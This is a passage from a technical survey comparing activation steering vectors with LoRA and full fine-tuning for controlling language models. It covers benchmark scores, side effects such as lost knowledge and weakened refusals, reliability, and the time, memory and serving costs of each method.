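They relabelled features of Gemma-2-9B using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and looked for features whose activity best predicted a tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little direct effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. They also chose each feature's strength using 20 answers instead of the five AxBench uses.

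With these labels, features from several forums scored about as high as the original LoRA result. On the concept score alone, they came close to prompting. Dropping the test for effects on the output made only a modest difference to the improvement.

The result does not show that SAEs have caught up with LoRA on the same task, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts than on the old ones, possibly because short tags are easier to understand. AxBench tests whether a method can produce a given concept, whereas this procedure searches for the concepts that the available features match best, so a user who wants a particular behaviour may find no good feature for it. The approach also failed on Llama-3.1-8B, where the researchers could not steer well with the available SAE.

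Part of the gain does seem real, because features the procedure selected steered better than random ones even when the judge used their original labels. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering with features as "controlled" damage to the model, and consider it more useful for research than for products.

### What closed the gap with LoRA

On the original AxBench concepts, a single trained vector now performs about as well as LoRA. In January 2025, ReFT-r1 scored 0.072 below LoRA, whereas the vector trained with RePS scores 0.006 above LoRA trained the same way. The results differed by model, however. At layer 20, LoRA led by 0.793 to 0.606 on the 2B model, while the vector led by 0.892 to 0.631 on the 9B model.

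The preference objective did not close this gap, because it raised both methods' averages by similar amounts, 0.070 for the vector and 0.074 for LoRA. The vector had already matched LoRA under the ordinary language-modelling loss, scoring 0.650 to LoRA's 0.640. By then, the training procedure had changed to include random strengths and a larger search for good settings. ReFT-r1's additional detection machinery probably had not held it back, since the similar vector without it in *Steer Like the LLM* scored the same.

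Steering then exceeded the published LoRA scores by editing more layers. With the language-modelling loss, fixed-strength vectors at all layers scored 0.792 and 0.757 at layer 20, while LoRA at four layers scored 0.723 and 0.578 in the tests by Wu, Yu and colleagues. Learning to imitate prompts added another large gain on the 9B model. LoRA could also edit every layer or learn to imitate prompts, but none of these scores comes from a LoRA that does either. Steering's lead is therefore due at least as much to the newer training methods as to steering itself.

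Vectors computed without training on the model's output still lag behind on these concepts. Difference in means still scores 0.239, and the higher SAE scores were measured on a different set of concepts. Computed vectors are competitive with LoRA mainly on broad goals such as tone, or when there are very few example answers to train on.

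## Side effects and robustness as control gets stronger

Fine-tuning and steering both have side effects, which usually grow as the control gets stronger. AxBench scores each method at one chosen strength, so its scores show little of this growth. Xu, Wu and colleagues, whose formula treats weight updates and steering vectors as changes to the same layer, measured the growth for both families in February 2026. They trained an unrestricted update to one weight matrix, a LoRA update to the same matrix, and a vector added to the residual stream. They then multiplied each by an adjustable strength $m$ and recorded how the model's probabilities changed.

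### Preference and utility

For each question, the researchers had two matched answers. One, $A_p$, shows the target concept, and the other, $A_n$, shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers the probabilities $P_p$ and $P_n$, and $s = P_p + P_n$ is their sum, the two measures are

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_p}{P_n}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Preference log-odds measure which of the two answers the model favours. Utility log-odds measure the total probability the model gives to both answers, which the researchers treat as a measure of its ability to write a sensible answer of either kind.

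Suppose a model gives $A_p$ a probability of 0.03 and $A_n$ a probability of 0.01. Its preference is $\log 3 = 1.10$ and its utility is $\log(0.04/0.96) = -3.18$. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.018 and 0.002, preference doubles to 2.20 and utility falls to −3.89. The edit makes the model favour the concept more strongly, but it also makes both good answers less likely. Because utility counts only these two reference answers, measured utility also falls when a model switches to a different but equally good answer.

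For all three kinds of change, preference rose almost linearly at small strengths, then flattened out. Utility peaked near $m = 0$ and fell as the strength grew in either direction, until it levelled off. A LoRA update also loses quality at high strength, so the problem is not specific to steering.

### Why strong edits do damage

Xu, Wu and colleagues explain the curves with the idea of an activation manifold, the limited region of activation space where a model's activations normally lie. Later layers have learned to process activations from this region. A small edit keeps the activation in or near it, while a large one pushes the activation outside, where the later layers process it less reliably. The researchers describe the loss of reliability with a validity factor:

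$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m-m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

Here $m_0$ is the strength at which the edited activation is closest to the usual region, $L$ sets how far the edit can go before validity drops, and $p$ sets how steep the drop is. The two log-odds then follow

$$\text{preference} = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = \beta' D(m) + b'$$

where $\alpha$ measures how well the edit lines up with the concept's direction, and $\beta$, $\beta'$, $b$ and $b'$ are constants. Strength affects preference in two ways, by moving the activation towards the concept and by reducing validity. It affects utility only through validity.

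For example, let $m_0 = \beta = b = 0$, $L = 4$ and $p = \alpha = 1$. At strengths of 1, 2 and 4, validity is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and preference is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Preference is highest at a strength of 2, where validity is only 0.5, and raising the strength further lowers both.

The formulas explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers fitted $m_0$, $L$ and $p$ separately for positive and negative strengths, giving the preference formula nine adjustable numbers. It can therefore match many smooth curves. In the example, setting $p$ to 0.5 makes preference level off instead of falling. The fits also don't measure how far any activation moved from its usual region, so the account is plausible but largely untested.

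### A matched comparison at one layer

The analysis led to a training objective called SPLIT. With $L_p = -\log P_p$ and $L_n = -\log P_n$, it minimises

$$\lambda_pL_p + \lambda_nL_n + \gamma\max\big(0,\; \theta - (L_n - L_p)\big)$$

The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The last term raises the preference log-odds, $L_n - L_p$, until they reach the target $\theta$. The table compares SPLIT with the ordinary language-modelling loss and RePS, the preference objective from the AxBench studies. The scores use AxBench's scale of 0 to 2.

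| Objective | Gemma, weight matrix | Gemma, LoRA | Gemma, vector | Qwen, weight matrix | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 1.454 | 1.519 | 1.449 | 1.129 | 1.318 | 1.580 |
| RePS | 1.636 | 1.653 | 1.555 | 1.416 | 1.401 | 1.641 |
| SPLIT | 1.623 | 1.641 | 1.648 | 1.433 | 1.636 | 1.650 |

Under SPLIT, the vector and LoRA were practically equal on both models. Each score averages only 80 answers, eight for each of ten AxBench concepts. If one answer drops from 2 to 1 on a single criterion, the average falls by about 0.006, which is the vector's lead on Gemma. With the other two objectives, the gaps were larger, but LoRA led on Gemma and the vector led on Qwen.

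The researchers matched the methods by location, which restricted LoRA to one MLP matrix in one layer. Wu and colleagues had applied it to four layers in AxBench, and Thinking Machines had found that it works best when applied to all layers. The experiment fairly compares small edits at one place in the network, but it doesn't test LoRA as engineers normally use it. The scores also aren't comparable with the published AxBench results, because the judge was a different model and the unaltered models already scored 0.495 and 0.471. With baselines that high, some concepts probably suited the questions without any control.

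A difference-in-means vector did much worse than the trained changes, scoring 1.055 on Gemma and 0.995 on Qwen. On a test of psychopathic tendencies, the unaltered models scored 50%, the vector reached only 53% and 55%, and every change trained with one of the three objectives reached at least 88%.

### SteerScope

A score that combines concept, relevance and fluency can't detect lost knowledge or weakened safety training. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues released SteerScope, an evaluation suite described in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning as baselines. They used 500 concepts for most methods but only 20 for full fine-tuning because of its cost.

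The suite has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the concept appears, and eleven measure side effects:

- relevance to the request
- fluency
- general knowledge
- language understanding
- mathematics
- obedience to instructions that a program can check
- truthfulness
- social bias, measured in two ways
- compliance with harmful requests
- refusal of harmless requests

The other three metrics measure how well the control carries over to other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much the result depends on which examples the researchers pick.

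To combine side effects into one number, the researchers divide each loss by the range of its metric and average the eleven results. A drop in general knowledge from 60% to 50% counts as 0.10, as does a drop in fluency from 2.0 to 1.8. This average can hide a serious problem. If compliance with harmful requests rose by 22 percentage points and nothing else changed, the average would be only 0.02.

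On both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompting baseline also caused greater composite side effects. The strongest method was the all-layer version of PSR, the edit trained to imitate a prompt. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, out of a possible 2, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Steering is still useful when a user needs a stronger effect than the prompt gives and can accept the greater side effects.

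Yang and colleagues also checked whether the result depends on weighting all eleven measures equally. They drew a million random sets of weights and tested whether any other method, including LoRA and full fine-tuning, beat prompting on both concept and side effects. When all sets of weights were equally likely, no other method did so in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, these figures dropped to 89% and 92%. A user who cares about only one or two side effects is therefore more likely to find a method that outperforms prompting.

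Methods trained by gradient descent generally balanced effect against damage better than computed vectors did. The ranking of methods also depended on which side effect was measured. On the larger model, most of these rankings agreed fairly well, but the ranking by refusal of harmless requests correlated weakly or even negatively with most of the others. A method that preserves knowledge and fluency may therefore still change how often the model refuses harmless requests. Some weak edits improved scores on unrelated tests. On the smaller model, reversing the vector removed the gains in general knowledge or turned them into losses, so those gains came from the vector's particular direction, not from small disturbances in general.

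### LoRA and full fine-tuning in SteerScope

The language test shows most clearly how LoRA and full fine-tuning affected ordinary answers. The table lists its results for English requests, with each method at the strength that gave the best overall score. Each figure is the change from the unaltered model's score, and scores range from 0 to 2.

| Method | 2B, concept gain | 2B, relevance loss | 2B, fluency loss | 9B, concept gain | 9B, relevance loss | 9B, fluency loss |
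|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 0.819 | 0.187 | 0.105 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.173 | 0.685 | 0.096 | 0.860 | 0.527 | 0.207 |
| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 | 1.225 | 0.389 | 0.130 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 |
| One vector, RePS | 0.919 | 0.479 | 0.169 | 1.387 | 0.663 | 0.142 |
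| Difference in means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 |

On the 2B model, LoRA expressed the concept more strongly than the vector trained with RePS and did less damage to relevance and fluency. On the 9B model, PSR achieved a much larger concept gain than LoRA with almost the same losses. Neither fine-tuning nor steering therefore has fewer side effects in general. Difference in means did the most damage relative to its effect, with a relevance loss more than 80% as large as its concept gain on both models.

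Full fine-tuning had slightly larger concept gains than LoRA but more than twice the relevance loss. This comparison is rough because it uses 13 concepts for full fine-tuning on the smaller model and 15 on the larger, but 50 for LoRA.

The set-up may have put LoRA at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues used rank 4 and applied LoRA only to the output matrix of attention in four layers, although Thinking Machines had found that LoRA does worse when restricted to attention. Yang and colleagues also tested LoRA at only one strength, while they chose the strength of most steering methods from 14 options. A lower strength might have preserved more relevance, and a higher one might have raised LoRA's low concept gain on the 9B model.

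### Other languages and less data

The researchers trained every method in English and then tested it on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention is the overall score gain in those languages divided by the gain in English. The table also shows the overall score gain when each method had only 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, though prompting needs none.

| Method | Retention, 2B (%) | Retention, 9B (%) | Gain from 24 examples, 2B | Gain from 24 examples, 9B |
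|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 100 | 95 | 0.785 | 1.062 |
| LoRA | 92 | 94 | 0.392 | 0.095 |
| Full fine-tuning | 68 | 83 | 0.375 | 0.320 |
| LoReFT | 79 | 80 | 0.534 | 0.587 |
| PSR, all layers | 92 | 96 | 0.628 | 0.914 |
| One vector, RePS | 57 | 76 | 0.202 | 0.583 |
| Difference in means | 46 | 88 | 0.027 | 0.209 |

LoRA carried over to other languages better than the single vectors. Most methods still produced the concept in other languages, but with worse side effects. For example, LoRA's relevance loss on the 9B model rose from 0.187 in English to 0.510 in the other languages. A weak method can also have high retention, meaning its gain in other languages as a percentage of its gain in English. A linear probe direction had the highest retention on the 9B model, 123%, but its gain in English was only 0.21.

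LoRA performed poorly with little data on the 9B model, where it gained 0.095 from 24 examples, compared with 0.690 from 144 examples in the English part of the language test. It trains only on answers that contain the concept, so it could use only some of the 24, but LoReFT has the same restriction and still gained 0.587. Difference in means and HyperSteer kept much of their full effect with only a few examples, though HyperSteer had already been trained on many concepts at once.

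The gains also depended on the choice of examples. Across five sets of 24 examples on the 2B model, the standard deviation of LoRA's gain was 0.10, about a quarter of its gain. For the RePS vector it was 0.08, or two fifths of its gain, and for difference in means it was larger than the gain.

### Steering in longer answers

Researchers have tested computed vectors, which had the worst balance in SteerScope, on the widest range of behaviours. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) used difference vectors at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B to produce 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, the trait score rose and then fell, as the validity formula predicts when the drop is steep. Coherence and relevance declined steadily from the start.

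Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. A careful user would probably see less damage than this, because the averages seem to include very high steering strengths.

How steering compared with prompting depended heavily on the kind of behaviour. On the same model, steering scored slightly higher for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misaligned behaviour such as sycophancy (71.3 against 69.4). It scored far lower for personas such as a pirate (67.1 against 88.7) and for public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply the facts that a convincing imitation needs. Their experiment on steering strength only partly supports this. Public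 figures again came last, but personas and formatting reached higher peaks than personality traits. The paper lists fine-tuning as a third method but gives no results for it.

Summaries allow a stricter test because a reader can check them against the source text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries by 13 models from three families. At strengths above 2, the models invented facts that suited the steering, especially when the target was sentiment. At still higher strengths, they repeated a few related words. Larger models could be steered more strongly before their summaries degraded.

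Prompting had almost no effect on quality in these tests, but on small models it gave less control than strong steering. On the smallest Llama model, a prompt for optimism raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27, while a vector raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Combining a prompt with a vector worked best. On Gemma 12B, a vector at strength 0.5 with a matching prompt changed sentiment about as much as a vector at strength 1.5 without one, so the user could stay well below the strengths at which the text broke down.

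A user can also set a limit on acceptable damage and look for settings that stay within it. Raj (2026) did this for contrastive activation addition in *How Far Can You Steer?*. With a 1% limit on capability loss, 37.5% of the settings were usable. A 3% limit raised the share to 72.7%, and a 5% limit added little more. Settings that passed could still damage abilities outside the protected benchmarks. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) found negligible losses in general knowledge for most tasks at moderate strengths. The large losses occurred when strengths could go up to 32, but even with a maximum of 5, the two worst tasks had an average loss of 9%.

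Steering one behaviour can disturb others, and the similarity between their vectors only partly predicts which ones. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered each of 67 behaviours in three models and measured the effects on the others. Similarity explained at most 23% of the pattern, so even two nearly perpendicular vectors can interfere. The paper introduces a forecasting method that ranks likely side effects before anyone steers the model.

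### Editing only the prompt

Some of the damage may come from editing every token. Bao and colleagues trained vectors that act on only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, and compared them with vectors that act on every token of the prompt and answer. They steered each model towards an unrelated concept while it solved a small selection of GSM8K mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy, with the steering score, from 0 to 2, in brackets.

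| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Prompting | 61.0% (1.03) | 88.6% (1.33) | 93.4% (1.47) |
| Vector on every token | 10.7% (0.66) | 8.6% (0.64) | 6.6% (0.75) |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 50.5% (0.36) | 68.4% (0.49) | 78.2% (1.04) |

Steering every token destroyed most of the models' ability to solve the problems, even on the largest model. Steering only four tokens preserved much more of that ability, but it also controlled the answer less on the two Gemma models. The prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, and four edited tokens seem to have had too little influence on the smaller models. On Qwen, the four-token vector both preserved more of the model's ability and controlled the answer better. Prompting outperformed both vectors on every model.

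On AxBench's much shorter prompts, four-token vectors scored higher than full-length ones on all three models. With the preference objective, they also scored higher than prompting on Gemma-2-2B (0.803 to 0.698) and Qwen (1.102 to 1.060).

Full-length vectors, which are applied to every token, are harder to override. When the user told the model to avoid the concept, these vectors at full strength were the most robust method and prompting was the weakest. Reducing their strength to 80% or 50% still left a tradeoff between robustness and general ability, though the four-token vectors balanced the two better.

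These results are compatible with the finding of Lanpouthakoun and colleagues that editing only the prompt lowers accuracy in mathematics. Their edits had to teach the model to solve the problems, while the vectors here had to add a concept without harming existing skills. Bao and colleagues did not test LoRA, so it is unknown whether a LoRA update trained to add a concept harms mathematics as much as a full-length vector does.

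### Inputs that move the wrong way

Average scores can also hide inputs on which a vector does the opposite of what the user wants. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) called this anti-steerability and found it in almost half of the inputs in many of the less reliable datasets. Part of the cause was irrelevant detail, such as whether the answer that matched the behaviour was labelled A or B. The researchers had balanced the letters when they built the vectors, so the bias came from how the model responded.

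In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) counted how often steering had the opposite of its intended effect, using the 36 behaviours and the Llama 2 model that Braun also studied elsewhere. They built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. For each test question, they measured the model's raw score for the answer that matched the behaviour minus its raw score for the other answer, with and without steering. The vectors raised this difference on average but lowered it for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least.

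A lowered difference does not always change the answer, because a small shift has no visible effect when the model strongly prefers one answer. Users would therefore see fewer reversals than these figures suggest. The experiments also used only multiple-choice questions. Even so, a 50% share means that for some behaviours, the push on any one question is about as likely to go the wrong way as the right way.

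Billa found a similar pattern among questions where steering failed to produce the target word. In the most common kind of failure (30–90% of cases), the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction, which Billa takes as a sign that the model did not represent the concept for that prompt. In another 10–27% of cases, the layer was so sensitive to small disturbances that steering had almost no controlled effect.

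None of these studies counted reversals under LoRA. A LoRA update might avoid some reversals because the change it makes to the model's activations can vary with the input, but this still needs to be tested. The standard deviations in SteerScope measure variation between training sets, not between individual inputs, so they don't show how often reversals occur.

### Forgetting after fine-tuning

The equivalent worry about fine-tuning is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities while a model learns something new. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 study by Biderman, Portes and colleagues, trained models on programming and mathematics and found that LoRA usually learned less of the new subject than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The limited size of a LoRA update thus partly protects against forgetting. The study compared LoRA only with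 other ways of training weights, so it doesn't show whether steering causes less forgetting.

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) introduces SKOP, a method that steers the query vectors in attention and uses a projection to limit side effects, and compares it directly with LoRA. The researchers used each method to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers more truthful, varying the number of training examples. With LoRA, the model's average score on four general benchmarks fell steadily as the number of examples grew, while with SKOP it stayed close to that of the unaltered model. SKOP also had a considerably stronger effect on truthfulness.

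This is evidence that LoRA can do more unintended damage than a carefully designed steering method. However, it comes from tests of one target behaviour with small sets of contrasting examples, which suit steering, and the researchers conclude only that fine-tuning does worse under such conditions. Ordinary LoRA is also a weak baseline for a steering method with a built-in safeguard. Some versions of LoRA have safeguards too, and *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) describes several that keep different subjects in separate adapters to reduce forgetting.

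### Loss of safety training

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even if every example in the new data is harmless. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) both cite several studies that found this, some using standard instruction datasets. The second paper lists several proposed reasons. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights. A model may also drift back quickly towards its original training, which involved far more data than its safety training.

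The model may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after its refusals weaken. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a linear probe can still detect harmfulness in the activations as refusals become less reliable, so the model is making less use of information that is still present.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model refuse more often. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which ordinary LoRA training on such data raised the refusal rate of a three-billion-parameter Llama model from 82% to 95%. SaLoRA, a variant that constrains the update to protect safety behaviour, raised it to 99%. A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the model also began to refuse reasonable requests. The outcome probably depends on the training data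 and the model, so engineers have to measure refusals again after each fine-tune.

### Which side effects both families have faced

The evidence for several of these weaknesses comes from only PEFT or only steering. The table shows which weaknesses the studies in this section tested for both on the same model.

| Side effect or weakness | Same-model evidence for both families |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant or clumsy answers | Yes, from SteerScope and Xu, Wu and colleagues |
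| Lost knowledge or mathematical ability | Yes, from SteerScope; *Don't Lose Focus* adds an average over general benchmarks |
| Social bias, harmful compliance and needless refusals | Yes, from SteerScope |
| Weaker control in other languages | Yes, from SteerScope |
| Dependence on the amount and choice of examples | Yes, from SteerScope |
| Inputs that move the wrong way | No, vectors only |
| Invented facts in summaries | No, vectors and prompts only |
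| Resistance to contrary instructions | No, vectors and prompts only |
| Forgetting after long training on a new subject | No, weight updates only |
| Weaker refusals after training on harmless tasks | No, fine-tuning only |

Most of the shared evidence comes from one suite and two models of the same family, and the suite tested LoRA at only one strength. Xu, Wu and colleagues varied LoRA's strength but tracked only preference and utility. Measuring all eleven SteerScope side effects at several LoRA strengths would show whether LoRA or a trained vector does less damage at the same level of control.

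## Measured costs of training, storing and running each method

Side effects are the hardest part of a method's overhead to measure. Time, memory and storage are easier.

### Training time

Full fine-tuning requires three calculations of about equal size for each weight matrix. The forward pass multiplies the matrix by its input. Backpropagation then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to that input, which earlier layers need, and with respect to the matrix itself. Freezing the matrix removes only the last calculation, so LoRA needs about two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning, plus a little for its thin matrices. A trained vector or ReFT edit in the first layer needs almost as much computation as LoRA, although it has far fewer parameters.

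Edits in later layers take less compute to train, because backpropagation can stop when it reaches them. If a 32-layer model has a trained vector after layer 15, each example goes forward through 32 layers and backward through 17, for a total of 49 layer passes, compared with 64 for LoRA in every layer. Computing a difference in means at the same place takes 15 layer passes per example, because each example goes forward through the first 15 layers once. Training the vector for three epochs takes 147 layer passes per example, about ten times as many.

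Measured times are short for both kinds of method. Feng and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to compute their AUSteer edit, with no more memory than the model uses to generate text. *ReFT* reports 18 minutes of training on 1,000 examples with one A100, an NVIDIA graphics processor. These figures come from different set-ups, so they don't show which method is faster. In Hill's experiment, LoRA took about three times as long as a LoReFT edit at layer 15, a larger gap than expected from the number of layer passes. LoRA's many small multiplications, which use a graphics processor inefficiently, may explain the rest of the gap.

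In reinforcement learning, the model also has to write the answers it learns from. In *EpiLoRA*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained a rank-64 LoRA on a model with 27 billion parameters, allowing answers of up to 8,192 tokens. With 16-bit weights, 100 training steps took 14.67 hours on one H100, a newer NVIDIA processor. Writing answers took 434 of the roughly 528 seconds per step, so a smaller adapter could have saved little time. Running the model with 8-bit weights cut the total to about 10 hours.

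### Training memory

Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, which take up 16 GB when stored as 16-bit numbers. Full fine-tuning adds 16 GB of gradients and, at the usual 32-bit precision, 64 GB for the optimiser's two running averages. The total is 96 GB, not counting activations.

A rank-8 LoRA on all seven weight matrices of every layer has 21 million parameters, or 0.26% of the model's total. Its parameters, gradients and running averages take about 0.25 GB, compared with about 50 KB for a single steering vector. LoRA saves 80 GB over full fine-tuning, but replacing LoRA with a vector saves only another 0.25 GB, because both methods keep the 16 GB of frozen weights in memory. Both also store activations for backpropagation, although an edit in a late layer needs fewer.

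Further savings must come from the frozen weights or the activations. Tran and Yu reduced the frozen part of a nine-billion-parameter model from 16.7 to 10.2 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 GB) by training on 8-bit weights. This also let them train the 27-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB processor, which could not hold that model's weights in 16-bit form.

### Storage

The sizes below are for Llama-3.1-8B with 16-bit numbers.

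| Change | Numbers stored | One behaviour | 1,000 behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at one layer | 4,096 | 8 KB | 8 MB |
| One vector per layer | 131,072 | 262 KB | 262 MB |
| Rank-4 LoReFT in every layer | 1,048,704 | 2.1 MB | 2.1 GB |
| Rank-8 LoRA on all seven matrices | 20,971,520 | 42 MB | 42 GB |
| Full fine-tuning | 8.03 billion | 16 GB | 16 TB |

The LoRA files that people publish are larger. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines the configuration files of 7,051 public adapters for seven popular models. The median rank was 16, and three quarters of the adapters changed all seven matrices. For models with eight billion parameters, the median file was 160 MiB (168 MB), mainly because people usually save adapters as 32-bit numbers. A thousand files of that size take 168 GB.

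Disk space for 42 or even 168 GB is cheap. GPU memory is scarcer, because adapters share it with the KV cache, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes 131 KB per token, so a 42 MB adapter uses as much memory as 320 tokens, and a steering vector uses a sixteenth as much as one token. Prompts and trained prefixes take up almost no disk space but occupy the cache while in use. A 100-token prompt needs 13 MB, although requests that begin with the same prompt can share that memory.

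### Running one LoRA adapter

A merged LoRA adds no running time, but merging into low-precision weights can lose small updates. If the stored values are 0.01 apart and the update to a weight is 0.004, rounding returns that weight to its old value. Tran and Yu explain that only updates larger than half the gap between stored values survive, so merging can erase a small fine-tune.

An unmerged LoRA slows a model far more than expected from its arithmetic. Tran and Yu measured the slowdown in vLLM, widely used open-source software that runs trained models for many users. On an H100, one rank-64 adapter raised Qwen3-8B's time per token by 49%, from 4.39 to 6.52 milliseconds. Tuning vLLM's adapter code reduced the time to 6.02 milliseconds. For each adapted matrix, reading the adapter's two matrices takes only about a microsecond, but the tuned code took about 13 microseconds because it runs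 a chain of small steps, each waiting for the one before.

The EpiLoRA system runs part of this chain while the processor is reading the main weights. This cut the time to 4.81 milliseconds, about 10% longer than the model takes without an adapter, so most of the delay came from the software.

An adapter adds proportionally more time when the base model runs faster. With vLLM's default code on an NVIDIA Blackwell processor, a rank-64 adapter increased the time per token by 16% with 16-bit base-model weights, 26% with 8-bit weights and 43% with 4-bit weights.

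### Many adapters on one model

Inference engines batch requests from many users so that they can read the weights once for all of them. If adapters are merged into the weights, users with different adapters can't share a batch, because they need different weights. The engine can instead keep the adapters separate, applying the shared weights to the whole batch and each user's thin adapter matrices only to that user's requests.

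In *S-LoRA*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) describe a system that, on one A100, served 8.05 requests per second with five rank-8 adapters for Llama-7B and 7.61 with 2,000. It kept the adapters in the computer's main memory and fetched only those that the current batch needed. With five separately merged copies of the model, throughput was 2.04 requests per second, and 100 copies did not fit in memory. Merging and unmerging one shared copy on demand was faster with a single adapter, but its throughput fell with more than two.

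The paper on Punica, another system from 2023, reported up to 12 times the throughput of four older systems. Kliukovkin notes that its comparison left out the older systems' overhead from switching adapters and ran vLLM without any adapters, which favoured the older systems. Later claims are harder to compare because, among the 62 serving systems he reviewed, 27 papers used "vLLM" as a baseline but the name covered at least five different set-ups. The reported gains ranged from a few percent to 57.9 times. The current vLLM has its own code for serving many adapters, partly derived from Punica's, so the early gains give little indication of what a user would gain today.

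Speed also depends on how well engineers have adapted the software to a model. Robinson, Saupe and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI*, added LoRA support for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs. In their first version, the first token from GPT-OSS 20B took ten times as long with LoRA as without it, because the software recompiled part of its code for every new text length. After they fixed this and made other improvements, the first token took 135 milliseconds and the model generated 144 tokens per second with eight rank-32 adapters loaded. Tuning for Amazon's own service improved these figures to 124 milliseconds and 171 tokens per second.

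*Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that when a batch mixes adapters of different ranks, common serving code sets up its calculations for the highest rank, which slows down the lower-rank adapters.

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment for consumer hardware, describing the overhead of three adapters on Qwen3-8B as minimal. Its main evidence is that throughput on an RTX 5090 rose from 889 to 1,683 tokens per second as simultaneous requests increased from 16 to 64. This shows that the adapters did not prevent scaling, but it does not show how fast the model would have run without them.

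### Why generated tokens cost more

Adapters slow down the writing of an answer more than the reading of a prompt. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues explain this with the number of operations that the processor performs for each byte it reads from memory. For LoRA's first matrix in 16-bit numbers, the ratio is

$$\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{bytes}} = \frac{1}{\frac1r+\frac1b+\frac1d}$$

where $r$ is the rank, $b$ is the number of tokens processed together and $d$ is the width of the model. With rank 8 and width 4,096, a single new token gives 0.9 operations per byte, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives 7.9. An H100 needs about 295 to stay fully busy. The adapter is always limited by memory speed, but a prompt makes much better use of each byte. During generation, every user in the batch may need a different adapter for just one token.

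The researchers sent 1,000 requests to Llama-3.1-8B in vLLM, choosing an adapter at random for each. Without adapters, the model produced 3,606 tokens per second. With 32 adapters, DiReFT applied only to the prompt was nearly as fast and had 1.93 times LoRA's throughput. LoRA therefore ran at roughly half the speed of the unadapted model, even at rank 1.

With 512 adapters, prompt-only DiReFT reached 2.21 times the throughput of ordinary LoRA, and prompt-only LoRA reached 1.83 times. Most of the gain therefore came from applying the edit only to the prompt, rather than from editing activations instead of weights. However, prompt-only edits were less accurate on some tasks.

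### Reusing cached text

Switching LoRA adapters in the middle of a conversation can also invalidate the existing KV cache, because the stored keys and values no longer match what the newly adapted model would compute. The engine then has to process the whole conversation again.

Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured this cost in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*. They used a base model to write an answer and then an adapter to evaluate it in 16 tokens. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, ordinary LoRA could reuse none of the cache, while Activated LoRA, which changes only how the model processes tokens after a chosen marker, reused 84%. With prompts of 65,000 tokens, Activated LoRA cut the evaluation time by a factor of up to 58. Engineers have to train adapters specially for Activated LoRA, usually at a higher rank than for ordinary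 LoRA.

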